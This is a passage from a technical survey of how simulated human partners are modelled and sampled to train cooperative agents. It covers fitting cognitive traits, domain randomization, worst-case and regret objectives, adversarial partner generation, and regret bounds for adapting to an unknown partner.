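Rogers and colleagues also estimated how much people differ in the rationality coefficient. They assumed that $\beta$ is uniformly distributed over an interval and fitted the interval's centre and width. The best fit for all the games together was 0 to 0.24, the widest interval possible around that centre because $\beta$ can't be negative. The payoffs were two-digit numbers of points. If two options are 10 points apart, the least rational student picks the better option 50% of the time, and the most rational student picks it 92% of the time.

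But the evidence for that spread is weak. Letting students differ improved the fit by less than 1% over giving all of them a $\beta$ of 0.10, and the improvement was not statistically significant in any single game. Differences between people mattered more in the model where they also underestimate one another. A designer would have to rescale the range for other payoffs. If a game pays 1 point where these games paid 10, the range for the same students would be 0 to 2.4.

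#### Types of listener

Some of the best evidence on how individuals differ in conversation comes from reference games like the colour game described earlier. Suppose a speaker is referring to one of two faces, one with glasses and one with glasses and a hat, and can mention only one feature. A literal listener who hears "glasses" has to guess. A listener who thinks about the speaker picks the face without the hat, because a speaker who meant the other one would have said "hat". Harder versions of the game need another round of the same reasoning.

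Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, gave people many such problems and found that listeners fell into groups matching three depths of reasoning. A model with a mixture of types explained the data better than a model with one type. Franke (2015) had reported in a seminar that the one-type model predicted individuals very poorly, and wondered whether other models that match group averages well would do as badly. A designer therefore can't treat a good fit to average behaviour as evidence that the simulated individuals are realistic.

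### Do people keep the same values in a new task?

A designer could measure reasoning depth once and reuse the numbers everywhere if it were a fixed trait like height. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested whether it is fixed by having the same people play two families of games. Four were "undercutting" games, presented as payoff tables, and six were guessing games, in which each player tries to hit a given multiple of the other player's guess.

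Georganas and colleagues found that people's levels of reasoning were moderately consistent across the undercutting games. Levels were not consistent across the guessing games, where even the ranking of players changed. A person's level in one family of games was also not correlated with their level in the other. Short tests of strategic reasoning and intelligence generally didn't predict people's levels either.

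The researchers suspect that the guessing games led people to use some other rule of thumb. When they changed the payoffs so that one guess was best whatever the opponent did, behaviour hardly changed and very few people chose that guess. Participants in an earlier study of the same games fitted the model much better, but they received longer instructions and had to pass a test on finding the best reply. The instructions may have taught some of them to reason in levels.

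However, levels do seem to carry over to some extent between similar games. Georganas and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 such games in which people's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in the second half, a correlation of about 0.6.

Instability in individuals is less of a problem for domain randomization, because the designer only needs to know how many people reason at each depth, not whether Ann reasons more deeply than Bob. But the mix of depths can change too. It was very stable across the undercutting games but not across the guessing games. When Rogers and colleagues fitted each of their games separately, the estimated average depth ranged from 0 to 13.9, although nearly all the same students played every game. Some of those extremes are surely failures of the model, since nobody reasons 14 levels deep.

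In that experiment, rationality carried over from game to game better than depth did. Using one value for all 17 games removed more than half of the depth model's advantage over random guessing, but less than a third of the advantage of a model with only a rationality coefficient. However, all the games had payoffs of similar size, which made it easier for a single coefficient to fit them.

A borrowed range is therefore a reasonable starting point for a task that closely resembles the original experiment. For other tasks, the designer should widen the range and check it against at least a few recordings of people doing the new task. An agent that will do several tasks should also train with partners whose planning depth changes between tasks. Otherwise it may learn to expect someone who plans well in the kitchen to plan well in every task.

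### Fitting the traits to recordings

Fitting the model to recordings of people doing the actual task avoids carrying parameter values over from other tasks, but the designer has to recruit people and needs a cognitive model whose predictions are easy to compute. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The designer can fit one set of parameters to the whole group, which hides the differences between people, or fit each person separately.

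Fitting each person separately tends to exaggerate the differences between people. In a group of identical people who each make 20 choices, with a 10% chance of error on each choice, about 12% will make no mistakes, and their best-fitting $\beta$ will be infinite. Another 13% will make at least four mistakes, which suggests an error rate of 20% or more. A designer who copied these estimates into the simulator would create a varied population from identical people.

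Hierarchical estimation lies between the two. It assumes that each person's traits come from a population distribution $p_\phi(\theta)$, where $\phi$ stands for things like its average and spread, and it looks for the population that best explains everybody's choices:

$$L(\phi) = \sum_i \log \int p_\phi(\theta) \prod_t h_\theta(b_{it} \mid s_{it})\, d\theta.$$

Here $b_{it}$ is what person $i$ did in situation $s_{it}$. The product runs over all of one person's choices with the same $\theta$, which assumes that each person's traits are stable. In the example, most of the variation would be attributed to luck, and the estimated spread would be narrow. In the Bayesian version, the designer also specifies beforehand which populations are plausible, and gets a range of possible values for $\phi$ instead of a single best one. Either way, $p_\phi$ can serve directly as the sampling distribution.

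This method still has weaknesses. If the designer assumes a bell curve but the population consists of beginners and experts, the simulator will mostly generate intermediate players, who don't exist in that population. The estimated ranges can also be too narrow. In Overcooked, the fitted parameters were too similar to provide varied partners. A model can also predict well with parameters that don't mean what their names suggest. Of the five published models that Wright and Leyton-Brown compared, the best predictor combined noisy choices with up to two levels of reasoning, but its fitted values were inconsistent with their intended interpretation. If a designer randomized such a parameter around its fitted value, it would be hard to say which human difference the simulator was varying.

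### Traits that occur together

Even with a good range for every trait, drawing the traits independently can produce combinations that real people don't have. Suppose half of a population are beginners, who plan one step ahead and press the wrong key 20% of the time, and half are experts, who plan five steps ahead and press the wrong key 2% of the time. If the simulator draws planning depth and error rate separately, half of its partners will combine a beginner's planning with an expert's accuracy, or the reverse. With five traits linked this way, only 1 partner in 16 would match a beginner or an expert on all five.

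Independent draws also make some real combinations of traits too rare. If the slowest 5% of people were also the most forgetful 5%, 1 person in 20 would be both. Independent draws would produce such a partner only once in 400 episodes on average. A designer who had prepared 45 partners in advance, as in the spacecraft experiment of Simmons and colleagues, would probably have none.

Real correlations are weaker than the ones in these examples, and researchers know little about most of them. In a dissertation on reference games, Mayn found that logical ability and the ability to reason about other people's mental states predicted performance, but working memory did not. Georganas and colleagues found a weak link between level-1 play and poor short-term memory in their games. A correlation measured in one task may therefore be no easier to reuse in another than a range is.

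Some models assume that traits are correlated. In the model by Rogers and colleagues that includes both depth and noise, level-2 and level-3 players have two and three times the $\beta$ of a level-1 player. At the fitted values, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 pick the better of two options that are 10 points apart 75%, 90% and 96% of the time. The model therefore excludes people who reason deeply but choose carelessly, though such people may well exist.

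A designer who has recordings can avoid guessing by fitting the model to each person and drawing one person's full set of fitted values at a time. This preserves the combinations of traits that occurred in the recordings, but it limits the simulator to the people recorded and carries over the errors in their estimates. Adding a little random variation around each person's values fills some of the gaps.

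### Offline domain randomization

Roboticists have a similar method for setting their ranges. Offline domain randomization fits the sampling distribution to existing recordings of the real system before training starts. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analysed it mathematically. With the partner type $\theta$ in place of the physical parameters, their method chooses the $\phi$ that maximizes

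$$\sum_{(s,a,s') \in D} \log \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p_\phi}\big[P_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of recorded steps, each consisting of a situation, the agent's action and the situation that followed. For each step, the formula asks how probable the outcome would be in a simulator whose parameters came from $p_\phi$. In their main version, $p_\phi$ is a bell curve with an adjustable centre and spread. It can also represent correlations between parameters.

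Fickinger and colleagues proved that, as the amount of recorded data grows, the centre of the fitted distribution approaches the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero. This requires that some setting of the simulator matches the real system, and that the recordings include situations in which different settings produce different behaviour. Recordings of a kitchen where no pot was ever full, for example, might reveal little about how far ahead a cook plans. Without such situations, the method can only narrow the parameters down to a set of values that fit the data equally well.

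The guarantee suits a robot arm, which has one true mass and one true friction, but it is a poor fit for a population of people. With enough recordings of one person, the fitted distribution would shrink to that person, and the agent would again be training with a single partner. With recordings of many people, there is no single true $\theta$, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The objective also loses information about individuals, because it averages over $\theta$ separately for each step. In the earlier left-or-right example, the population with fixed habits and the population of coin-flippers both give every step a probability of one half, so the formula can't distinguish them. The hierarchical formula can, because ten lefts in a row from one person have a probability of one half in the population with fixed habits but only 1 in 1,024 among the coin-flippers. A designer who borrows the method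 for human partners should therefore group the recordings by person.

#### The price of uniform sampling

Fickinger and colleagues motivate the method with an earlier result about uniform sampling, which they tightened. If the simulator has $M$ possible settings that are clearly distinguishable and an episode lasts $H$ steps, the trained agent's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most of the order of

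$$M^3 \log(MH).$$

Three traits with five values each give 125 partner types. Adding a fourth trait with five values raises that to 625 and increases the bound more than 125-fold, which is a reason not to add traits or widen ranges just in case.

However, the bound is a poor guide to how much reward the agent would actually lose. The analysis assumes that the agent earns at most 1 point per step, so it can't fall short by more than 400 points in a 400-step episode. Even with 125 types, $M^3$ is almost two million, so the bound would be informative only if the constant it leaves out were tiny. The practical evidence is better. Fickinger and colleagues report that DROPO, an offline method that fits both the average and the spread, beat uniform sampling on standard robotics benchmarks, although those benchmarks involved physical parameters, not people.

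### Refitting the human model as the agent improves

Recordings made before training can't show how people will behave with the finished agent, the chicken-and-egg problem mentioned earlier. i-Sim2Real, the table-tennis project, addresses this by collecting new recordings as the robot improves.

Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues began by having a person throw balls at a robot that didn't respond. They fitted a simple model of the player to those throws, trained the robot against it in simulation, and then continued training on the real robot with a real player. At first the robot could return some balls but struggled to keep a rally going, because the model was fitted only to throws at an unresponsive robot. These games provided the first recordings of a person rallying with the robot. The researchers refitted the model to those recordings, went back to simulation and repeated the cycle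 a few times.

The final robot managed rallies of 22 hits on average and 150 at best. The researchers compared it with a robot that had trained in simulation and the real world without the repeated refitting. For 80% of the players, rallies with the refitted robot were 70% to 175% longer. Across all rallies, the average gain was only about 9%. Skilled players have the longest rallies, so they count most in that average, and the advanced player's rallies did not improve.

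The most relevant test for working with strangers used a player who had taken no part in the training. The refitted robot kept about 70% of its earlier performance, while the comparison robot kept about 30%. This suggests that the refitted robot had learned something about how people rally in general, not just the habits of its training partners.

To do this, Abeyruwan and colleagues need repeated sessions of human play, which most users of simulated partners are trying to avoid. Each refit also makes the simulated players more like the people who took part in those sessions. If the robot frustrates beginners and they stop coming, the next model will be based mostly on experts. To prevent this, a designer would need to keep recruiting different kinds of players or keep some of the earlier simulated players in the mix.

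## Does training on a broad range serve the average person or every person?

After choosing a range and mix of traits, the designer still has to choose a training objective. The training loop described earlier maximizes the average reward over partners. A designer could instead maximize reward for the worst-off partner or the worst-off fraction of partners, or minimize the largest gap between the reward the agent earns with a partner and the best it could have earned with that partner. These objectives can lead to different behaviour even with the same simulated partners.

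### Four targets

Let $J(\pi,\theta)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average with partner type $\theta$. In this notation, the average target, or expected return, is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\theta)\big].$$

The worst case, or maximin, ignores how common the types are and counts only the one with which the agent does worst:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_\theta\; J(\pi,\theta).$$

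Conditional value at risk is the mean over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of partners. If $q_u(\pi)$ is the agent's score with the partner who ranks a fraction $u$ of the way up from the bottom, the target is

$$\max_\pi\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q_u(\pi)\,du.$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a soft version of the worst case.

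Regret compares the agent's score with the best that any policy could have earned with the same partner, $J^*(\theta)$. Minimax regret keeps the largest such shortfall as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\; \max_\theta\; \big[J^*(\theta)-J(\pi,\theta)\big].$$

Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROTATE* that minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing average reward, because $J^*(\theta)$ doesn't depend on the agent. Minimax regret differs from maximizing average reward only because it minimizes the largest regret rather than the average.

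Suppose nine in ten partners are expert cooks and the rest are novices. In each of ten rounds, the agent can specialize, doing only its own half of the work, or cover, doing some of its partner's half too. Specializing earns 10 points with an expert and 0 with a novice, while covering earns 6 with either. An agent that specializes in the first round can tell from the score which kind of partner it has and switch to covering if it has a novice.

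| Policy | Expert | Novice | Average | Worst case | Mean of worst 10% | Mean of worst 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always specialize | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Always cover | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Specialize once, then adapt | 100 | 54 | 95.4 | 54 | 54 | 77 | 6 |

Adapting is the best of the three by average and by regret. Always covering is better by the worst case because it gives the novice 6 more points than adapting does, though it gives every expert 40 fewer. The ranking by conditional value at risk depends on what fraction of the worst outcomes is averaged. Covering is better for the worst tenth, which consists only of novices, but adapting is better once the fraction exceeds 11.5%, because it then includes enough experts.

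### Why a wider range may not help the novice

The adaptive policy has to remember the first round. An agent without memory treats both kinds of partner alike, and it does better on average by specializing in experts, which leaves every novice with nothing. If the designer had started with experts only and then widened the range to include one novice in ten, this agent's behaviour wouldn't change. Specializing remains the better choice until novices make up more than 40% of the partners, because their weight in training determines how much the agent loses by failing them.

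Memory doesn't guarantee protection either. In a task that lasted one round, the agent would have no time to adapt. If only 1 partner in 1,000 were a novice, learning to switch would raise the average score by just 0.054 points out of about 100. The randomness of training could easily mask such a small gain.

Vinitsky and colleagues found that training on a wide range hurt performance on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied the robot's mass and the friction of the ground, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times its normal value. The agent ran well at low friction but much worse elsewhere. Over its training range, it averaged 3,864 points, while an agent trained without variation averaged 5,659.

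The averaging objective, which the researchers suspected, can't be the whole explanation. A policy that maximized the average over this range would have scored at least 5,659, since a policy with that score exists. When the researchers moved the friction range to 0.5–1.5, the problem disappeared and domain randomization produced the most robust agent. They concluded that optimization difficulties were part of the cause. So training on a wide range can hurt some partners even when neglecting them doesn't raise the average.

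### Why the worst case breaks down in cooperation

A designer who cares about the novice might therefore train for the worst case. A common method is to add an adversary, a second learner whose reward is the negative of the agent's. In competitive games, the adversary finds weaknesses that the agent then learns to fix, but in a cooperative task it can just stop cooperating, without exposing any weakness the agent could fix.

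Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage, meaning that a player acts against its own interests in the game because its training objective rewards this. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) describes a simple case in which a partner can leave the playing area immediately, which ruins the score without giving the agent any practice with an unfamiliar way of working.

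Wang and colleagues measured the effect by training agents with a series of partners whose only goal was to lower the agent's score. In a game where two players gather apples, these agents collected 19% of the apples with unfamiliar partners, while agents from every other method collected more than 60%. They also came last in a version of Overcooked where the cooks must hand each other ingredients. In both tasks, even their score with their worst partner was the lowest of any method, although their training was meant to protect that score. They did best of all in a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone.

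Optimizing for the worst case can also fail without an adversary that learns. Suppose the range in the cooking example also includes the partner mentioned earlier who always blocks the delivery counter, so no policy earns anything with them. All three policies then have a worst case of 0, and the objective can't distinguish between them. If every agent instead earned exactly 20 points with this partner, an agent that earned 20 with everyone would be rated equal to one that earned 60 with novices and experts.

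Regret handles these partners better. No agent could have done better with them, so every agent's regret is zero and they don't affect the comparison. But searching for partners that cause high regret can still produce unhelpful ones. In a small game that Wang and colleagues analyse, one partner lets the agent earn 5 whatever it does, and another lets it earn 1 if it chooses well and 0 if it doesn't. Regret can be above zero only with the second partner, so an adversary that maximizes regret will copy that partner, even though it is worse for every possible agent.

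Several research groups have tried to keep the benefits of an adversary by limiting what it can do.

### Several weak adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues limited the adversary's strength. Their simulated robots took motor commands between −1 and 1, and the adversary could change a command by at most 0.25, so it could disturb the robot but not take over its motors.

Even a weak adversary can teach the wrong lesson if there is only one. Imagine a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north. The robot learns to push north all the time, and it may fall over when the wind stops. The researchers therefore trained the agent with $n$ adversaries, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_n$:

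$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\phi_1,\ldots,\phi_n}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi,\phi_i).$$

In each episode, the program picks one adversary at random. The agent learns to raise the reward, that adversary learns to lower it, and the other adversaries stay unchanged. If the agent becomes too good at resisting the north wind, another adversary can do better by blowing from the south. The objective doesn't require the adversaries to differ, so the researchers relied on random starting weights and noisy training to make them differ.

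They trained each kind of agent ten times on each of three robots. The tests used eight new combinations of high and low friction on different parts of the body, and produced these average rewards:

| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
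| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training with three adversaries worked better than training with one on every robot, though only by 2% on Ant, where five did no better than one. Domain randomization still scored best on two of the three robots. The researchers also swapped adversaries between training runs, and this test gave stronger evidence for using several. Agents trained with one adversary did very badly against an adversary from another run, while agents trained with three still did well.

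On Hopper, adding adversaries improved the results up to three. With more than three, the results roughly declined, which may be because each adversary got less training.

None of this work involved people, and a limit of 0.25 on a motor command has no obvious human equivalent. The closest might be a simulated partner whose cognitive model chooses most of its actions while an adversary chooses the rest.

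### Adversaries who move like people

People also cause failures without meaning to, for example by stretching out an arm at an awkward moment. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, developed a method called RIGID to search for such failures. It trains a simulated patient to make a robot fail while still moving like an ordinary patient. If $h_0$ is the ordinary simulated patient and $h$ the altered one, training maximizes

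$$-J(\pi,h)-\lambda\, D(h\,\|\,h_0),$$

where $D$ measures how different their movements are. With $\lambda$ at 0, the patient learns to wreck the task by any means. With a very large $\lambda$, it behaves almost exactly like the ordinary patient.

To estimate $D$, RIGID trains a second network to tell the two patients' movements apart, alternating between training this network and training the altered patient. It repeats this for values of $\lambda$ spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, finds the pair of values between which the naturalness of the movements changes most, and tries more values between them.

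Each altered patient then becomes a point on a graph. One axis shows how often the network mistakes the altered patient's movements for the ordinary patient's, and the other shows how badly the robot does. The outermost points form the natural-adversarial frontier. A smaller area under it indicates a more robust robot.

He and colleagues used the itch-scratching task from their earlier work. A robot given standard training nearly always succeeded with the patient it had trained with, but RIGID found many failures with patients whose movements passed as ordinary 40% to 80% of the time.

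The researchers compared the frontiers of two robot policies with the behaviour of real people in virtual reality. Eight newcomers used the robots normally, and one of the researchers deliberately tried to make them fail. All of this behaviour fell inside the frontiers, so at any level of naturalness RIGID had found a patient who caused more trouble than these people did. Fifteen other people compared RIGID's movements with those of users at a similar level of naturalness and saw no large difference. These results are encouraging, but a test with eight users and one researcher can't show that the search found every kind of failure.

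The researchers also compared four ways of training the robot:

| Training | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success with ordinary patients |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.630 | 100% |
| Randomized patients | 0.584 | 83% |
| Population of patients, with a learned summary of each | 0.668 | 95% |
| Standard, then more training on RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 100% |

Randomizing the patients made the robot more robust, but it then failed about one ordinary patient in six. The existing methods are described as improvements, yet by this measure the population method, which He and colleagues introduced in 2022, did slightly worse than standard training. Further training on RIGID's own failures gave the best result, which isn't surprising because the measure also came from RIGID.

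The network learned what counts as natural from a simulated patient, so it might classify a real patient's tremor as unnatural. It also has no memory, which makes it poor at finding failures that depend on timing. He et al. acknowledge both limitations.

### Changing only the weights

A designer can also leave the partners as they are and change how often each one appears. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) do this in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*. With $\beta(\theta)$ as the weight of partner $\theta$, their worst-case version solves

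$$\max_\pi\; \min_\beta\; \sum_\theta \beta(\theta)\,J(\pi,\theta).$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Measure the agent's score with each partner.
3. Move weight towards the partners with low scores, or towards those with high regret in the regret version.
4. Improve the agent under the current weights and return to the second step.

In the cooking example, the weight would move towards the novice. An agent that can adapt would still specialize in the first round unless novices made up more than 87% of its partners, in which case it would do better to cover from the start.

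The solution comes with a guarantee. If the real mix contains only partners from the training set, the agent's average score can't fall below its worst-case score in training, whatever the proportions. For other partners the guarantee weakens quickly. If every real partner's action probabilities are within a total difference of $\varepsilon$ of some training partner's in every situation, the worst case can drop by up to

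$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon\, T^2\, r_{\max},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward in one step.

The first test was three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. The agents trained with nine simple opponents, such as one who always defects. The game is small enough to calculate exactly, and each target came out best on its own measure:

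| Target | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Worst case | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

Villin and colleagues then tested the agents with 512 opponents similar to the training ones. The worst-case agent's lowest score stayed at 3.00. The formula allowed a drop of 11.25, which is too large to guarantee anything. The worst-case agent also had the highest average score, 8.34, compared with 8.07 for the equal-weights agent.

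Its training had a serious side effect, though. The worst opponent always defects, so the agent encountered too little cooperation to learn how to respond to it. The researchers assume that the agent's choices make some difference to its score with every partner, which rules out the person who blocks the counter. But a constant defector satisfies this assumption, because defecting against one earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0, so such a partner can still dominate training.

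The second test used a version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen. The researchers trained one set of ten partners for training and another for testing, and varied how much each partner cared about the other's reward and about avoiding losses. With the unfamiliar partners, the results over three training runs were:

| Target | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
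| Equal weights | 151 | 34 | 327 |
| Worst case | 196 | 66 | 266 |
| Minimax regret | 172 | 65 | 248 |

The worst-case agent even averaged higher with its training partners, scoring 267 against 210 for the equally weighted agent. A policy that maximized the average would have had the highest one, so the worst-case objective itself can't explain this result. As with Half-Cheetah, equal weighting seems to have made learning harder. In one of the two kitchens, the equally weighted agent scored close to 0 with at least one partner throughout training. Villin and colleagues suspect that shifting weights act like a curriculum, giving the agent more practice where it needs it.

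The protection carried over only partly to new partners, with whom the worst-case agent's lowest score was 66, compared with 225 with its training partners. The regret version also requires an estimate of the best possible score with every partner, which means training a separate agent for each. Inaccurate estimates may be why it did worse than the worst-case version.

### Difficult but competent partners

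ROTATE, Wang and colleagues' method, generates new partners but rewards them for being competent. It alternates between training a partner and training the agent.

While the agent stays fixed, a new partner learns alongside a helper, a second agent that learns to work with that partner as well as possible. The difference between the helper's score and the agent's score is an estimate of the agent's regret. In the simplest version, the partner $h$ maximizes

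$$\big[J^*(h)-J(\pi,h)\big]+\lambda\,J^*(h).$$

The term in brackets rewards the partner for being hard for this particular agent to work with, and the last term rewards it for being good for someone to work with. The new partner joins a collection of all the earlier ones, and the agent trains with partners drawn from it with equal probability.

Wang and colleagues proved that the last term sets a minimum level of competence. If the best possible partner allows a score of $R_{\max}$ and the agent's lowest score with any partner is $R_{\min}$, then

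$$J^*(h)\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda R_{\max}+R_{\min}}{\lambda+1}.$$

With values of 100 and 0, setting $\lambda$ to 1.5 guarantees that somebody could earn at least 60 with the new partner.

The simple version measures competence only from the start of an episode, which leaves a loophole. A partner could cooperate perfectly with its helper but stop cooperating as soon as the agent did anything the helper wouldn't do. ROTATE therefore measures both regret and competence from the situations that come up during play, including those that arise only with the agent.

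The researchers checked this in a five-round game where both players earn a point by making the same choice, heads or tails. A third option, sabotage, costs a point and ends the game. Partners trained to maximize regret alone were almost certain to choose sabotage in more than a third of the possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never did. When the researchers required competence only from the start of the game, the average probability of sabotage was still 21% at the largest $\lambda$ they tried.

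In the main test, agents from ROTATE and six other methods played the apple game and five Overcooked kitchens with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners per task. ROTATE had the highest average and the highest worst case in every task except the kitchen where each cook can work alone. It beat the strongest rival, CoMeDi, by 175 points to 145 in one small kitchen, but only by 107 to 104 where the cooks have to pass ingredients. But with its worst partner in the small kitchen, ROTATE reached only 34% of the best score anyone had achieved with that partner.

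When paired with clones of human players, ROTATE's agents scored 61% to 87% of what the clones scored with copies of themselves. CoMeDi scored slightly higher than ROTATE in two kitchens but dropped to 43% in another. These results suggest that ROTATE avoids severe failures more reliably, though a clone only approximates a person.

The agent still trains for average performance across partners, because it draws them from its collection with equal probability. Wang and colleagues considered favouring the worst partners but worried that training would stall on conflicts that no agent can resolve. For example, the agent and its partner may have to reach for different objects at the same moment. If one partner always takes the left object and another always takes the right, any choice the agent makes will fail with one of them.

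Another way to keep partners reasonable is to restrict which ones the adversary can choose. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, start with a network that generates cooperative partners from lists of numbers. Their adversary chooses the numbers that maximize the agent's regret but can't alter the network. A designer with a cognitive model could similarly let an adversary choose the partner's traits within the sampled range. The result would depend on that range. If the range included an error rate of 100%, an adversary trained to minimize reward would probably choose it.

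### When the average is the right target

For many applications, the average is a sensible choice. If the mix of simulated partners matches the people who will use the agent, and they behave as simulated, the average is the score the deployer can expect per user. Among 1,000 users in the cooking example, the 100 novices would score 600 more points in total if the agent always covered instead of adapting, but the 900 experts would score 36,000 fewer.

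The average is also less sensitive than the worst case to mistakes at the edges of the range. The most awkward partner a designer includes can determine the worst case on its own, but if that partner appears once in 10,000 episodes, it has almost no effect on the average.

A high average can still hide failures with some people, as with the caregiving robot mentioned earlier. A novice whose robot always specializes gets a bad result every day. The calculation is also unreliable if the weights are wrong.

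A deployer who thinks failing a novice is worse than the lost points reflect can change the reward accordingly. For the agent without memory, always specializing stops being the best choice on average once it loses more than 300 points in each ten-round episode with a novice. Showing the agent novices in more than 40% of its training episodes would have the same effect. In principle, an agent that remembers the first round needs neither change, because adapting already scores highest on average, but extra novices would give it more practice at noticing them.

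## When can an agent work out which kind of person it is working with?

An agent that trained with many kinds of partner can adapt to a new one only if it remembers what that partner has done. In the left-or-right game described earlier, an agent that guesses once and then copies its partner loses only half a point on average, however long the game lasts. An agent without memory can't average more than half the points. If it always goes left, it earns every point with half the partners and nothing with the rest. If it flips a coin, it earns about half the points with everyone.

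Real partners are harder to work out than these. How much the agent loses while finding out about them depends on how different they are, how long the task lasts and whether the agent can recover from its mistakes.

### The latent Markov decision process

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) analysed this loss mathematically in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, treating domain randomization as a latent Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a reward for each step and a rule that gives the chance of each next situation. A latent one has several such rules. One is selected at random at the start of each episode and applies until the episode ends, but the agent is not told which. If each rule describes how the task unfolds with a different type of partner, this is the training loop described earlier.

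In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best policy needs to know only the current situation. In a latent one, earlier events are evidence about the partner, so the best policy is usually history-dependent. It chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far:

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots, s_t).$$

Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the history-dependent policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward over $M$ equally common types. They then ask how large this policy's regret is with the real partner, $\theta^*$. In the previous section's notation, this regret is $J^*(\theta^*) - J(\pi,\theta^*)$.

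The analysis assumes that the real environment is one of the $M$ in the training set. With people, this means that some setting of the simulated partner's traits reproduces the real person's behaviour exactly, which is unlikely. The results therefore describe the best case, and they don't address how an agent can cope with someone unlike all its training partners.

### How much the agent loses while it finds out

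Chen and colleagues' results depend on how clearly the types differ and whether mistakes are reversible:

| Condition | Shortfall over $H$ steps | Example with people |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different types, reversible mistakes | At most of order $\log^3 H$ | Cooks who are either fast or slow |
| Possibly similar types, reversible mistakes | At most about $\sqrt{H}$, apart from a logarithmic factor | Cooks who differ slightly in speed |
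| Irreversible mistakes | Can be proportional to $H$ | A patient who refuses further help after an injury |

#### Clearly different types

Types count as clearly different if, for every pair, there is at least one situation and action after which the chances of what happens next differ by a total of at least $\delta$. Suppose the agent steps into the narrow corridor from the first section. One partner steps back 90% of the time and another 50% of the time. The chance of stepping back differs by 0.4, and so does the chance of staying put, so $\delta$ is 0.8. In this case the shortfall is at most of the order of

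$$\frac{D\,M^3 \log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of possible situations and $D$ measures how long it takes to recover from a mistake. This is the result that Fickinger and colleagues later tightened.

To prove it, Chen and colleagues constructed a policy that seeks out situations in which the types behave differently, rules out the types that don't fit what it observes, and then does whatever is best with the one that remains. The policy that training finds may work differently, but its average performance can't be worse. An agent working with people may also have to create such situations. For example, if it always chops the onions itself, it never learns whether its partner can chop them.

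#### Similar types

Similar partners take longer to tell apart. If one kind of partner goes left 90% of the time and the other goes right 90% of the time, an agent that initially considers both equally likely needs between two and three rounds on average to be 95% sure which one it is working with. If the figures are 55% instead of 90%, it needs about 136 rounds, but a wrong guess then loses it only 0.1 points per round instead of 0.8.

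This trade-off explains the square root. Detecting a difference of size $\Delta$ takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ observations, and until then the agent may lose about $\Delta$ per step. The worst case is a difference of about $1/\sqrt{H}$, where the agent is still unsure at the end and has lost about $\sqrt{H}$. Chen and colleagues proved that for any policy, there is a set of types and a real partner from that set with whom the policy falls short by at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$.

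#### Irreversible mistakes

Both upper bounds assume that the agent, if it acts suitably, can get from any situation to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. Chen and colleagues show what can go wrong without this assumption, using an example that amounts to a choice of doors. Behind one door, the agent earns a point at every step for the rest of the episode. Behind the others it earns nothing, and it can't go back. The types differ only in which door is good, so the agent learns its partner's type too late to use it. With ten doors, it chooses wrongly nine times out of ten and then misses nearly all the points it could have earned, however long the episode is.

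An agent's mistakes can be hard to undo because people remember them. A cook can clear away a badly placed onion in seconds, but a user who has switched the assistant off may never switch it on again. If a person eventually forgives a mistake but only after a long time, $D$ is large, and the upper bounds grow with it. An agent should therefore try to learn about its partner through actions it can undo. For example, a caregiving robot could move slowly near a patient and see how they react before touching them.

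#### Short encounters

An agent gains less from learning about its partner when the encounter is short. In the left-or-right game with perfectly predictable partners, having to guess in the first round loses the agent, on average, 25% of the available points in a two-round game but only 0.5% in a hundred-round game.

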